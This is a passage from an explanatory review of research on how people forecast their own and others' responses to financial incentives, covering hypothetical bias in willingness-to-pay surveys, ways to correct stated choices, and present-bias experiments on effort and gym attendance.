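When a task is dull, people can make the opposite mistake and underestimate how well they would do without pay. In one of seven experiments by psychologists working in Britain and Japan, 50 British adults practised a word-association task for a minute, then predicted how they would feel after doing it for 20 minutes. On a seven-point scale, they predicted ratings of 4.77 for engagement and 3.31 for enjoyment, but afterwards they gave ratings of 5.35 and 4.15. The psychologists suggest that people find ways to make a boring task interesting while they do it, but cannot foresee this.

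In another experiment, which measured performance as well as feelings, 167 Japanese students crossed out every letter "e" in English academic articles for between one and 20 minutes. Half earned one yen, about a cent, for each letter. The unpaid students crossed out more letters than they had predicted, and the difference grew with the length of the task. The paid students' predictions were about right. If this is typical, people overestimate how much small payments improve their performance because they underestimate how well they would do without pay.

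The experiment supports this only for brief, tedious tasks with tiny payments. Even there, the difference in reported engagement between paid and unpaid students was not quite statistically significant, and both groups enjoyed the task more than they had expected. But the experiment shows that when people mispredict how pay will affect them, they don't always underestimate its effect. Students imagining a blood donation may picture themselves as generous, while students imagining 20 minutes of crossing out letters probably picture themselves as bored.

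### Forecasting how other people respond to pay

Dunning advises people to predict their own behaviour by asking what others would do in the same situation, or by letting someone who knows them a little make the prediction. This works for questions about incentives only if people can predict how others respond to incentives.

Experts can predict how other people respond to incentives quite well when they have some data. In *What Motivates Effort?*, DellaVigna and Pope (2017) asked 9,861 online workers to press two keys alternately as fast as possible for ten minutes, and tried 18 ways of motivating them. Paying one cent per 100 points raised performance by 33 percent over no payment for points, and paying ten cents raised it by another 7 percent. They gave 208 academic experts the results for these three payment levels and asked them to forecast the other 15. On average the experts correctly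 ranked all six treatments in which the workers earned nothing extra for their own effort, such as comparisons with other workers or payments to charity.

The experts' largest error was about very low pay. Some psychologists believe that a tiny payment can crowd out motivation, making people work less than they would for no pay, and the experts on average expected a crowding-out effect of 12 percent. Workers who earned a tenth of a cent per 100 points performed 24 percent better than those who earned nothing for points. The experts also expected people to work harder when a charity received ten cents instead of one, but the larger donation made no difference.

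DellaVigna and Pope also made forecasts from 42 earlier papers on similar treatments, and the average error was more than twice that of the experts' forecasts. But the experts knew how this kind of worker, doing this task, had responded to three rates of pay, and few people have such information when they argue about incentives.

### One rate of pay or two

People who forecast without such data often overestimate how much pay matters, partly because they compare two rates. In *The Impact of Joint versus Separate Prediction Mode on Forecasting Accuracy*, Imas, Jung and colleagues (2022) paid online workers either 2 or 10 cents for each link they found to a picture of an exotic flower, up to 30 links. No worker knew about the other rate. Some forecasters predicted the average number of links for each rate, and others predicted it for only one.

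| | Extra links at 10 cents compared with 2 cents |
|---|---|
| Forecasters who considered both rates | 8.4 |
| Forecasters who considered one rate | 1.9 |
| Workers | 2.6 |

Forecasters who considered both rates expected more than three times the real effect. Those who considered only one rate were nearly right as a group, although none of them had compared the two. Overestimating the effect can lose employers money. In a second experiment with a different task, people acting as managers chose among three wages, and most picked one higher than the wage that would have maximised their profit.

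Asking "Would people work less if taxes rose?" means comparing two situations, as the forecasters who considered both rates did. This could partly explain why people think others respond strongly to money. But the experiment fits some real changes better than others. A new employee may not know what the firm paid last year, while a worker whose tax rises will probably notice and make the same comparison as the forecaster. Imas and colleagues did not test how well people forecast responses to changes that workers know about.

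Comparison alone also does not explain why people treat themselves as exceptions. Balcetis and Dunning's students considered both versions of the jigsaw experiment and still predicted that they would behave the same way in each.

### Projecting one's own state

Forecasters may also assume that others feel as they do. In *Failures in Forecasting*, Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch (2023) had workers do a tedious task five or 20 times, then asked how much more of it they would do for extra pay. Other people did the same task and were rewarded for accurately guessing the workers' answers. When the forecasters were as tired as the workers, their guesses were accurate on average. Fresh forecasters overestimated how much tired workers would do by about 50 percent, and tired forecasters underestimated how much fresh workers would do by about 21 percent.

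Only about half of the fresh forecasters' error came from not yet knowing how tedious the task would become. Some forecasters, while fresh themselves, accurately predicted on average what fresh workers would do. When asked again after 20 rounds, they lowered their guesses by about 19 percent and became less accurate, although they knew the task better.

This seems to conflict with Epley and Dunning's finding that people judge others by base rates. Both findings can be true if people use base rates when they have them and rely on their own feelings when they don't. Students have seen many classmates walk past a charity stall, but the forecasters had never seen anyone else do the tedious task. Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein found something similar in trade. People value an object more once they own it, but owners and buyers each expected the other side's valuation to be closer to their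 own than it was, partly because they misjudged how much they would value the object in the other role. Scopelliti (2015) cites research showing that people underestimate how much social anxiety will affect both themselves and others when they have to perform in public.

In such cases, asking people about others does not correct the error in their self-predictions, because they answer by consulting themselves. Someone with a secure job predicting how unemployed people would respond to a benefit cut may be doing little more than imagining the cut as a person who still has a salary.

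### Betting on other people's goals

Observers can also fail because they know too little. However, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, found that people underestimate how long their own tasks will take but not how long other people's will. When predicting their own times, people focus on their plan and discount similar tasks that took longer than expected. If observers avoid this mistake, a market where many of them bet on whether someone will meet their goals should be accurate.

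In *Crowds Believe in You*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied 6,150 markets on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on yes-or-no questions. In these markets, 1,660 people asked about their own futures, such as whether they would go to the gym three times that week. A market's price reflects how likely traders think a "yes" is. The final prices implied that 49.4 percent of the markets would end in "yes", but only 45.0 percent did. In markets about outside events, such as elections, the prices were only 0.9 percentage points too high.

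The error came from the observers, as the excess appeared within a day of trading even when the person with the goal never placed a bet. Nearly all the markets opened at a default price of 50 percent. Observers pushed down the prices of outside events, which happen less often than that price suggests, but hardly did so for personal goals. Markets about outcomes people would not want, such as a relapse or an illness, were not overpriced. Wishful thinking on the person's behalf could explain this, but so could a lack of information, since a stranger who reads "Will I finish my thesis draft by Friday?" learns the plan but not how the last three drafts went. Traders who had dealt with the person before did no better than strangers, which counts against friendly bias as the main cause.

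Chen and colleagues conclude that the advantage observers have in laboratory studies did not appear on Manifold. But the markets did not record what people would have predicted for themselves, so they cannot show whether observers would have been more accurate. Laboratory observers were also a little too optimistic, by 13 points about daffodils and 6 points about voting. The markets' error of 4.4 points is no worse than that, and is far smaller than the errors students made about themselves. The market prices were also poor at distinguishing people who would succeed from those who would fail, which limits how much any general correction can help. When Chen and colleagues adjusted later forecasts for the bias in earlier markets, accuracy improved by only 1.5 percent.

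Much of the correction came late, from the people the markets were about. Their bets accounted for 38 percent of the price movement towards the right answer, compared with 9 percent for the creators of markets about outside events. Someone who has promised to go to the gym three times this week knows by Saturday how many times they have been. People predicting what they or someone else would do under a basic income have no such progress to check.

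## The same choice with imagined and with real stakes

Nobody can yet compare what people say they would do under a national basic income with what they do under one, but researchers can make the same comparison for smaller choices. They ask one group what it would choose and give a comparable group the same choice for real. Epley and Dunning's charity appeal had this design, though economists have mostly used the design to study what people would pay for things. *The effects of financial incentives in experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) describes a 1995 experiment on purchases of a juicer, chocolate and a calculator. About 31 percent of people said they would buy, and 9 percent bought when the offer was real.

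If researchers assign people to the groups at random, the groups differ on average only in whether the stakes are real. Any gap between their choices that is too large to be chance is then hypothetical bias, and researchers can estimate it without knowing what any particular person would have done in the other group.

Researchers also need a way to find out what people would really pay. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, describe a common method. Each person states the most they would pay for an item, such as a mug, and the researcher then draws a price at random. Anyone who named at least that price has to buy the mug at the drawn price. Someone who values the mug at $6 has no reason to name another amount, because naming $8 could oblige them to buy it for $7, and naming $4 could lose them the chance to buy it for $5.

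The "real" choices in these comparisons still mostly take place in experiments. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, by Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, sorts the benchmarks that researchers have used by how realistic they are. In 39 studies, the benchmark was an experiment in which at least some choices had consequences. Only seven studies used choices that people made in ordinary life without knowing they were being recorded. The economist Wuyang Hu, quoted in Crane's *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (2018), is cautious about experimental spending because people sometimes know that researchers are watching. If that makes them spend more freely, the comparisons understate the bias.

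### How much people overstate what they would pay

Governments and courts sometimes have to value things that nobody sells. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, lawyers had to put a dollar value on cleaning up the oil and protecting the animals. Researchers can use surveys to ask people what such things are worth to them, but the answers are useful only if the researchers know how much people overstate these values.

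Economists have compared stated and real payments since the 1970s, and several reviews have combined the results. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) used 28 studies that measured both stated and real values in money and by the same procedure. For *Understanding hypothetical bias* (2018), Penn and Hu searched more than 500 articles and analysed 131 studies. Kanya, Saghera and colleagues reviewed 50 papers in *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* (2019) because health economists rely on such surveys. Schmidt and Bijmolt considered only consumer goods. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* combines 462 observations from 87 studies.

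| Review | Stated value as a multiple of real value |
|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues | 1.35 (median), 2.60 (mean) |
| Penn and Hu | almost 2 |
| Kanya and colleagues | 3.2 (simple average), 1.79 or 2.37 (pooled) |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 1.21 |
| *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* | about 2 |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of average. A ratio of stated to real value cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit, so a few extreme studies can pull up the mean. Suppose ten studies find ratios of 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.8, 2.5 and 25. The median is 1.35 and the mean is 3.78. Without the last study, the median would be 1.3 and the mean 1.42. Murphy and colleagues' data are similarly skewed, with a largest ratio of 25.08. Across their 83 comparisons, the average stated value was $26.55 and the average real value $11.69, a ratio of 2.27. Dividing the median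 stated value by the median real one gives 1.96. For a single new survey, the median ratio of 1.35 is the best guess of these, but the mean is higher because an occasional survey is wildly wrong.

Kanya and colleagues' figure of 3.2 is also a simple average. Pooling the studies with more weight on the precise ones reduced it to 1.79 for studies that compared sums of money and 2.37 for studies that compared the percentages of people willing to pay. They also found that many studies surveyed the two groups differently, so some of the gap may come from the questions rather than the stakes.

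The reviews also included different studies. Murphy and colleagues left out 13 that reported only the percentage of people who said yes. These may well have had larger ratios, as such studies did in Kanya and colleagues' review. In the juicer experiment, for example, 31 and 9 percent make a ratio of 3.4. Schmidt and Bijmolt's lower figure comes from goods that people buy in shops, while many of the other studies concern public goods such as conservation, which few people have paid for directly. Bernheim, Björkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference from Hypothetical Evaluations*, also say that people overstate most when a choice seems virtuous. This fits the students who bought fewer daffodils for charity than they had expected to.

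Schmidt and Bijmolt found a larger bias for expensive products and for specialty goods, which people make an effort to seek out. They had expected this because a budget limits only real purchases, so someone without $900 can still imagine paying that much for a bicycle. Murphy and colleagues also found that the bias grows with the amount stated. One of their statistical models implies that people who say $10 would pay about $10, while people who say $32.50 would pay half that. But their simplest model, which predicts real payments from stated ones alone, implies that people who say $10 would pay about $4.90. They warn that their results depend heavily on the choice of model because no theory explains where the bias comes from.

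The reviews also disagree about some of the causes of the bias. Murphy and colleagues found more bias in studies of students, though nearly all of those took place in groups, which might be the real reason. Penn and Hu found students no less reliable than other people. When the same people answered both the imagined and the real question, Murphy and colleagues found a smaller bias, perhaps because people try to be consistent, whereas Schmidt and Bijmolt found a larger one. With this much disagreement, nobody can correct a new survey by dividing its answers by a standard number.

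### Where real stakes change little

Imagined choices match real ones less well for willingness to pay than for some other decisions. Camerer and Hogarth reviewed 74 studies in which people earned nothing, a little or more for their performance. Most often, money made no difference to average behaviour, although it often made behaviour less varied. This was true of trading in markets, bargaining and some choices between gambles. Camerer and Hogarth suggest that people who volunteer for experiments often try hard without pay, and that some tasks are so easy or so difficult that extra effort does not help. When money did change choices that had no right answer, it mostly made people less generous and less willing to take risks. Camerer and Hogarth interpret this as people giving a more realistic and less flattering picture of themselves.

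Many of the 74 studies in Camerer and Hogarth's review compared small payments with larger ones, so the review is less reassuring about imagined choices than it may sound. *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* (Fitzgerald, 2026) counts 36 that compared imagined stakes with real ones. In 26 of these, the imagined stakes changed the typical value of at least one outcome. Camerer and Hogarth also noticed that introducing a payment made a difference more often than increasing one.

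Imagined choices about patience are a good guide to real ones. In *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same*, Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues (2020) asked people to choose 20 times between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. They randomly assigned people to receive what they chose, a one-in-ten chance of it, or nothing. Among 119 people in a laboratory in Spain and 721 in villages in Nigeria, those who only imagined the money chose much as the paid group did. The Spanish groups had about 40 people each, too few to detect a small difference, so the Nigerian result deserves more weight. Neither choice is especially flattering in this task, and sums of money are easy to imagine accurately. A one-in-ten chance of payment did change people's choices, which is a problem for the many experimenters who use such lotteries to save money.

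Whether people are as generous with real money as with imagined money can depend on how much is at stake. Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025), in *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games*, asked 1,195 people in Britain to divide £1 with a stranger. Those with real money gave about as much as those with imagined money. When another 308 people were asked to divide £5, those with real money were more selfish than at £1, while those with imagined money hardly differed. In another test of 299 people, only about 30 percent of those who read that the payments were "hypothetical" understood that nobody would be paid, and only about 10 percent did when the instructions described an imaginary situation. What people gave depended more on whether they thought the money was real than on what the instructions told them. Some published comparisons of real and imagined stakes may therefore have compared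 people who expected money with people who thought they might get some.

Charles Holt and Susan Laury reported a similar result about risk in 2002. Their participants made ten choices between a safer gamble, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10, as the chance of the higher prize rose from 10 to 100 percent. People who dislike risk stay with the safer gamble for longer. When Holt and Laury multiplied the prizes by up to 90 and paid them in real money, people chose the safer gamble about seven times out of ten instead of about five. When the multiplied prizes were imaginary, choices hardly changed. People who imagined a gamble that paid $346.50 or $9 did not foresee how cautious they would be if the money were real.

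### Errors in level and errors in response

The imagined choices in Holt and Laury's study would have described real behaviour well at small stakes, but they did not show how behaviour changed when the real stakes rose. Anyone who wants to know whether incentives work needs to know about that change. In the following invented example, a café asks customers whether they would buy a slice of cake at $2 and at $4, and later sells the cake at both prices.

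| | Buy at $2 | Buy at $4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, stated | 60% | 45% | down 15 points |
| Case A, actual | 40% | 25% | down 15 points |
| Case B, stated | 60% | 50% | down 10 points |
| Case B, actual | 40% | 15% | down 25 points |

In case A, customers overstate their purchases by 20 points at both prices, so the error cancels when the café subtracts one answer from the other. In case B, they overstate by 20 points at $2 and by 35 points at $4, so the café predicts less than half the real fall in sales. In general, if *b*(*p*) is the stated share minus the actual share at price *p*, the error in the predicted response is *b*(4) − *b*(2), which can't be worked out from the bias at one price alone. If customers had stated 30 percent at both prices when the actual figures were 40 and 20 percent, their average answer would have been right, but the café would have expected the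 price to have no effect.

Whether a bias cancels also depends on how the researcher measures the response. In case A, actual sales fall by 37.5 percent, from 40 to 25, while stated sales fall by only 25 percent, from 60 to 45. If the customers had instead overstated by half at each price, stated sales would have fallen from 60 to 37.5 percent. The café would then have predicted the percentage fall correctly but overestimated the fall in percentage points.

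The café would make a worse mistake if it didn't ask about the $2 price because it already knew that 40 percent of customers buy at that price. In case A, it would compare this 40 percent with the 45 percent who say they would buy at $4, and conclude that doubling the price attracts customers. Comparing how many people work now with how many say they would work under a basic income is the same mistake, because only the second figure contains the hypothetical bias. Linek's comparison group in the German survey guards against this.

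Fitzgerald argues that economists have often confused two kinds of error, bias in people's average answers and bias in the measured effect of a change. Researchers usually test for hypothetical bias by comparing average answers under real and imagined stakes, and several recent studies have found no significant difference. But most modern experiments measure the effect of some change, such as adding a sustainability label to a food. To learn whether imagined stakes distort that effect, a researcher has to vary both the label and the stakes, and see whether the label makes the same difference under real stakes as under imagined ones. Fitzgerald re-analysed three experiments that did this. The bias in the average answer was often a misleading guide to the bias in the effect, and sometimes the two had opposite signs.

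The direction of a response seems easier to predict than its size. *Hypothetical nudges provide directional but noisy estimates of real behavior change* (2025) compared people's answers to imagined scenarios with the results of five field studies of nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented that leave the options and prices as they were. The researchers wrote four kinds of scenario for each study and gave them to 16,114 people. The answers nearly always showed the right direction, but their estimates of the size varied too widely to use in cost-benefit analysis. Nudges are not incentives, so this is only indirect evidence about pay and prices. But arguments about incentives are usually about size too. For example, few people believe that a basic income would make anyone work more, so the dispute is mainly about how much less people would work.

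### Asking the question better

Researchers have tried to remove hypothetical bias by changing the question. One method, known as cheap talk, is to warn people that respondents tend to overstate what they would spend and ask them not to. Another is to stress that their answers will count, for instance because a decision will depend on them. Researchers can also ask people how sure they are and count only the confident ones as buyers. In Penn and Hu's analysis, according to Crane, the warning reduced the bias by 41 percent, stressing that answers count reduced it by 95 percent, and asking about certainty reduced it by 99 percent. Haghani and colleagues list about a dozen methods, including oaths, budget reminders and extra time to think. They recommend always using at least one, although the results vary.

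Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga, in *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments*, regard the effectiveness of the warning as uncertain. One reason may be that some of the studies that found no benefit had little bias to remove. Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, found that warnings work better where the bias is larger.

The 99 percent figure also needs care, because researchers who ask about certainty have to decide how certain people must be for their "yes" to count. Suppose 40 of 100 people say they would buy something, 30 of them put their certainty at eight or more out of ten, and 20 put it at ten. If 20 people really buy, a cut-off of ten removes the whole bias, while a cut-off of eight leaves half of it. Researchers can't know which cut-off to use without data on real purchases.

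These methods are meant to correct the level of the answers, and a method that lowers every answer by the same amount would not change the predicted response to incentives. Bernheim and colleagues tested how several of these methods affect that response. They recruited 365 people at Stanford University and asked them about 189 snacks, each at 25 cents and at 75 cents. About 30 people made real choices, and the researchers carried out one choice for each of them, picked at random. These people came in mid-afternoon, when students tend to be hungry, and had to wait half an hour afterwards with no food except anything they had bought. Other groups answered hypothetical questions in different forms.

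| How the change was estimated | Change in the share buying at 75 cents compared with 25 cents |
|---|---|
| Real choices | −7.5 points |
| Hypothetical choices | −15.9 points |
| Hypothetical choices after a warning about overstating | −18.8 points |
| Counting only people who were "very likely" to buy | −12.9 points |
| Asking the same about other people of one's own sex | −9.1 points |
| Asking for the most one would pay | −26.6 points |

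In real choices, 28 percent bought the average snack at 25 cents and 20 percent at 75 cents. People with imagined money exaggerated their response to the price, and the warning made them exaggerate more. The people making real choices also saw both prices, so seeing both did not cause the exaggeration, though it may have misled the forecasters in Imas and colleagues' experiment. Bernheim and colleagues suggest that people answering hypothetical questions exaggerate how much any relevant condition affects them.

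The question about other people came closest, as Dunning's advice would suggest, but apparently by luck. Across snacks, the correlation with the real change in purchases was only 0.25 for predictions about others, compared with 0.44 for ordinary hypothetical choices. Bernheim and colleagues think people may have answered more randomly when asked about others, which would have shrunk the difference between their answers at the two prices.

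### Correcting imagined choices with real ones

The answers in the snack experiment got the number of buyers wrong, but the snacks that many people said they would buy were mostly the ones that many people bought, with a correlation of 0.75. Bernheim and colleagues propose using the answers as evidence for predicting behaviour, instead of treating them as the prediction. *Do Hypothetical Choices and Non-Choice Ratings Reveal Preferences?* (Bernheim, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2013) presents an early form of this method.

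1. Collect real choices for many options, each under whatever condition happens to apply to it. For snacks, this is the share of people who buy each one at its present price.
2. Ask similar people, who are not the ones making the real choices, what they would choose. Ask about every option under both conditions, the present one and the one of interest.
3. Estimate how real and stated choices are related, using only the conditions that exist. In the simplest version this is a straight line, *Y* = *a* + *bH*, where *H* is the share who say they would buy a snack at its present price and *Y* is the share who do.
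4. Put the stated choices for both conditions into this equation and subtract. The estimated effect is *b* times the average change in the stated choices.

In the equation, *a* accounts for any overstatement that is the same for every option, so it cancels out in the subtraction. *b* corrects the exaggeration in the stated change. In the snack experiment *b* was about 0.5, so for each extra point in the share of people who said they would buy a snack, the share who did rose by half a point. Half of the stated change of 15.9 points is about 7.9 points, close to the real change of 7.5.

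To test the method under realistic conditions, Bernheim and colleagues pretended that each snack had only one price and that sellers tended to charge more for popular snacks, as real sellers might. Comparing expensive snacks with cheap ones would then have shown a difference of only 2.5 points, because the expensive ones were also better liked. The method came close to the true difference without using information about which snacks were popular. Versions that combined several kinds of hypothetical answer gave estimates between 7.1 and 8.1 points. The question about other people, which had seemed the most accurate when taken at face value, gave the worst corrected estimate, 4.7 points.

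They then pretended that every snack cost 75 cents and nobody had ever seen one sold for 25 cents, which is like the situation of a government considering a new policy. With ordinary hypothetical choices, the method estimated an effect of 8.2 points, and it estimated 8.4 points when the only known price was 25 cents. With the question about the most people would pay, it estimated 7.8 points from real choices at 75 cents but 14.7 points from real choices at 25 cents. Fewer than half of the people said they would pay 25 cents for only a handful of the snacks, so the researchers had almost no evidence at that price about how unpopular snacks sell. At 75 cents many snacks fell below half, and the relation between stated and real purchases was different for them. A straight line fitted to the popular snacks therefore gave the wrong answer for the rest.

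The second test took place on a website where the public lends small sums to borrowers around the world. For some borrowers, a sponsor matches what lenders contribute, and Bernheim and colleagues wanted to know how much faster this raises money. Matched loans raised money much faster than unmatched ones, but sponsors might have picked borrowers who appealed to lenders anyway. The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which they arranged matching funds for about a tenth of new small loans, chosen by the last digit of the loan's number. They also showed 833 online workers 300 loan pages, some of which they had edited to add or remove the notice about matching. The workers guessed how quickly each loan would raise money and said how likely they and a typical user would be to lend.

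The researchers measured speed on a scale similar to a logarithm. In the experiment, matching raised speed by 1.24 on this scale, which for a typical loan means raising money about three and a half times as fast. The plain comparison of matched with unmatched loans gave 2.55, or nearly 13 times as fast. The method gave between 0.90 and 1.63, depending on which answers it used, or between two and a half and five times as fast. These estimates are much closer to the experimental result, but their range is wide, and the experiment's own margin of error is too large to show which version was best. Fewer than a quarter of the workers had ever visited the website, so this mostly tests predictions of what other people would do.

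The method works only if stated and real choices are related in the same way under the new condition as under the old one. Bernheim and colleagues could check this for snacks because they had real choices at both prices, but a government considering an untried policy cannot. The relation would differ if a new condition changed how people turn their wishes into actions. For example, someone who says they would take the bus if petrol became expensive might also move house, change jobs or share a car, none of which they thought of when they answered. Bernheim and colleagues have since revised the method to let the bias differ between conditions, but the researcher still has to learn from observed choices how it differs.

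The bias can also be uneven when people have experienced only one of the two conditions. Bernheim and colleagues point out that people may describe their choices under their current condition almost perfectly, because they remember them, and still misjudge their choices under the other. For example, when a worker answers questions about the present and about a basic income, the answer about the present may need almost no correction, so it can't be used to estimate how much correction the answer about the basic income needs.

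The method is also hard to apply to a basic income. In the snack experiment, researchers could use the real sales of 189 products to judge how far to trust people's answers, but a country has only one labour market and one proposed income. A researcher could look for many smaller decisions about work and money in which both the answers and the choices are known, such as offers of overtime at various rates, but would then have to assume that people misjudge a lifelong income in the same way as an extra shift. Bernheim and colleagues also advise against the method when each setting it compares is a different individual, because people differ in how their answers relate to their actions. If one person keeps half of their promises to themselves and another keeps nearly all, the average correction would be wrong for both.

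## Experiments in which people forecast their own later behaviour

The snack study compared one group's answers with another group's purchases, so it could not show whether any particular person had judged themselves correctly. Some economists instead follow the same people over time. They ask each person how often they will go to the gym next month, or how many dull tasks they will do next Thursday, if each visit or task pays a stated amount. The economists later pay at those rates and record what each person does. Asking about several rates also lets them compare how strongly people expect to respond to pay with how strongly they do respond.

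The conditions in these experiments are explicit, and people usually forecast their behaviour a few days or weeks ahead, so wrong forecasts are unlikely to come from vague questions. Economists most often test present bias as an explanation for these errors.

### Effort now and pay later

Economists describe present bias by a number, β, which is the weight a person gives to anything that happens later compared with what happens now. A β of 1 means no present bias, while someone with a β of 0.8 treats a later reward as worth 80 percent of its value when they have to work for it now. A second number, β̂, is what the person believes their β will be when the time comes. It equals β for people who know their own bias and 1 for people who are completely naive about it.

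Suppose a worker chooses effort *e* on a given day and is paid *w* per unit a month later. The discomfort of the effort is *e*²/2, so each unit is harder than the one before. On the day, the worker maximises β*we* − *e*²/2, where β is the weight the worker then puts on later pay. One more unit adds β*w* in discounted pay and *e* in discomfort, so the worker stops where these are equal, at *e* = β*w*. If a researcher asks beforehand, the worker predicts an effort of β̂*w*, where β̂ is the value of β the worker expects to have.

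A naive worker with a β of 0.8 who will earn 10 per unit therefore forecasts 10 units and does 8. At a rate of 20, the same worker forecasts 20 and does 16. The worker forecasts too much work at both rates and also overestimates the effect of the higher rate, expecting to do 10 extra units but doing only 8. This mistake would lead workers to exaggerate the effect of higher pay rather than deny that it has one.

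The error is in the opposite direction when the pleasure comes first and the discomfort comes later. Let *w* be the enjoyment a drinker gets from each drink, less its price, and let *e*²/2 be the discomfort the next morning after *e* drinks. In the evening the drinker maximises *we* − β*e*²/2 and so has *w*/β drinks, while the forecast is *w*/β̂. If cheaper drinks raise *w* from 10 to 20, the drinker has 10/β more drinks, while the forecast increase is 10/β̂.

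| | *w* = 10 | *w* = 20 | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker's forecast | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Worker's effort | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| Drinker's forecast | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Drinker's consumption | 12.5 | 25 | 12.5 |

The worker and the drinker make the same forecasts, but the worker responds less to the incentive than forecast and the drinker responds more. An official who is sure a bribe would not tempt them is more like the drinker, because the money arrives at once and any disgrace comes later.

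The model assumes that workers enjoy their pay on the day it arrives. This is only roughly true, because people with savings can spend money before or after they receive it. In many experiments on present bias, people therefore choose when to do unpleasant work, which nobody can save or borrow.

### Paying people to forecast accurately

Rewarding people for accurate forecasts of their own behaviour gives them a reason to think carefully, but they also control the outcome. Fedyk (2016), in *Asymmetric Naïveté*, explains that people may therefore change what they do to match the forecast, and that those who expect this may deliberately forecast what they wish they would do, using the reward to hold themselves to it.

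A small reward for accuracy can be enough to make people match their forecasts. Suppose the worker above has forecast 10 units at a rate of 10, and will receive a bonus next month if that is exactly right. On the day, the worker would prefer to do 8 units, which are worth 0.8 × 10 × 8 − 8²/2 = 32 to them, while 10 units are worth 30. They also discount the bonus by a factor of 0.8, so any bonus above 2/0.8 = 2.50 makes the extra two units worthwhile, a small sum compared with the 100 they earn for the work itself. The researcher would see a perfect forecast and might conclude that the worker has no present bias.

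Paying people for accurate forecasts may change the behaviour they are forecasting, and Acland and Levy (2014), in *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, write that this problem has no accepted solution. Researchers can keep the rewards small and check whether their size matters. Fedyk paid half of the participants 10 to 40 cents for each correct forecast and the other half nothing for accuracy, and the results were much the same. Fedyk reports that Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin also found that the size of the bonus made little difference in their experiment on tedious work. In *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021), people forecast their daily phone use and could earn either $1 or $5 for being within 15 minutes. The larger reward made the errors slightly smaller but changed neither the average forecast nor the average use. At these amounts,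 paying for accuracy does not seem to have altered behaviour much.

Acland and Levy measured people's forecasts of their own gym attendance without paying for accuracy. They offered people coupons that paid a fixed sum for every gym visit in a given week, and measured how much money each person would accept in place of the coupon. Someone who values a coupon paying $2 per visit at $6 presumably expects to go about three times. But a person who dislikes risk or finds the extra visits tiresome will value the coupon at less than they expect to earn from it, and a person who wants a push to exercise may value it at more.

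### Forecasts of gym attendance

Economists had reason to suspect that people overestimate how often they will exercise. In "Paying Not to Go to the Gym" (2006), Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier used the records of American health clubs to show that members on a flat monthly fee paid over $17 per visit on average, although a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 per visit. Acland and Levy point out that this does not prove the members misjudged themselves, because people who know they are lazy might choose a flat fee so that each visit feels free. DellaVigna and Malmendier's evidence of misjudgement was that members who had stopped going were slow to cancel.

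In autumn 2008, Acland and Levy recruited 120 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, who said they did not exercise regularly at a gym. Almost half had not visited the campus gym in the previous 37 weeks. Everyone received $25 for going once in the first week. Half could then earn $100 by going twice a week for four weeks, and 80 percent of that half did. Before and after that month, Acland and Levy directly asked both groups to forecast how often they would go in each of five later weeks, with a coupon and without one. At the end, they surprised nearly everyone with one real coupon. The gym's card readers recorded the visits.

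Before the month of payments, people forecast 2.5 to 5.5 times as many visits as they made, and after it they forecast two to four times as many. They also overestimated the effect of the coupons.

| Pay per visit | Extra visits a week, forecast | Extra visits a week, actual |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| $2 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| $3 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| $5 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| $7 | 3.7 | 2.4 |

The errors are in the direction the worker's model implies, but the model explains only part of them. Acland and Levy estimated that their participants were unaware of about two-thirds of their present bias, so someone with a β of 0.7 would believe it was 0.9. In the model, this person would overstate their response to pay by 29 percent. At $1 a visit, participants overstated it about threefold. Most of the excess came with the first dollar, since raising the pay from $1 to $7 added 2.0 visits to the forecasts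 and 1.9 to actual attendance. Perhaps people expected even a small coupon to finally get them to go. The final sample had 111 people with one coupon each, so the actual attendance figures are too imprecise to support firm conclusions about any single row.

As with Manski's yes-or-no answers, some of the gap could come from people reporting the most likely outcome. Someone with a 40 percent chance of going three times, a 30 percent chance of going twice and a 30 percent chance of not going at all would say three, but would go 1.8 times on average. The coupons help rule this out as the main explanation, because their value depends on the average number of visits, not the most likely number. Before the month of payments, people forecast about 4.7 visits with a $5 coupon, which would earn them $23, and valued the coupon at about $21. The two methods gave similar forecasts, and both were far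 too optimistic.

These values also suggest that people did not think they needed help going to the gym. If they had expected to skip it against their better judgement, they might have paid extra for an incentive to go. Acland and Levy found no sign of this, and a measure of people's dislike of risk did not explain the low values.

Offering people a contract that restricts them is a less reliable way to find out whether they know their own weakness. In "Who Chooses Commitment?" (2022), Carrera, Royer and colleagues let gym members choose between a sum of money with no conditions and the same sum paid only if they attended often enough. Someone confident of their discipline gains nothing from the condition, so accepting it seems to show that a person knows they need help to attend. But about half of the people who accepted such a contract also accepted one that paid only if they stayed away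 from the gym. Few people need help to stay away, so many of them were probably choosing carelessly or trying to please the researchers. Carrera and colleagues prefer to compare what people would pay for an incentive with what they expect to earn from it, as Acland and Levy did with the coupons.

### Tedious work and a late email

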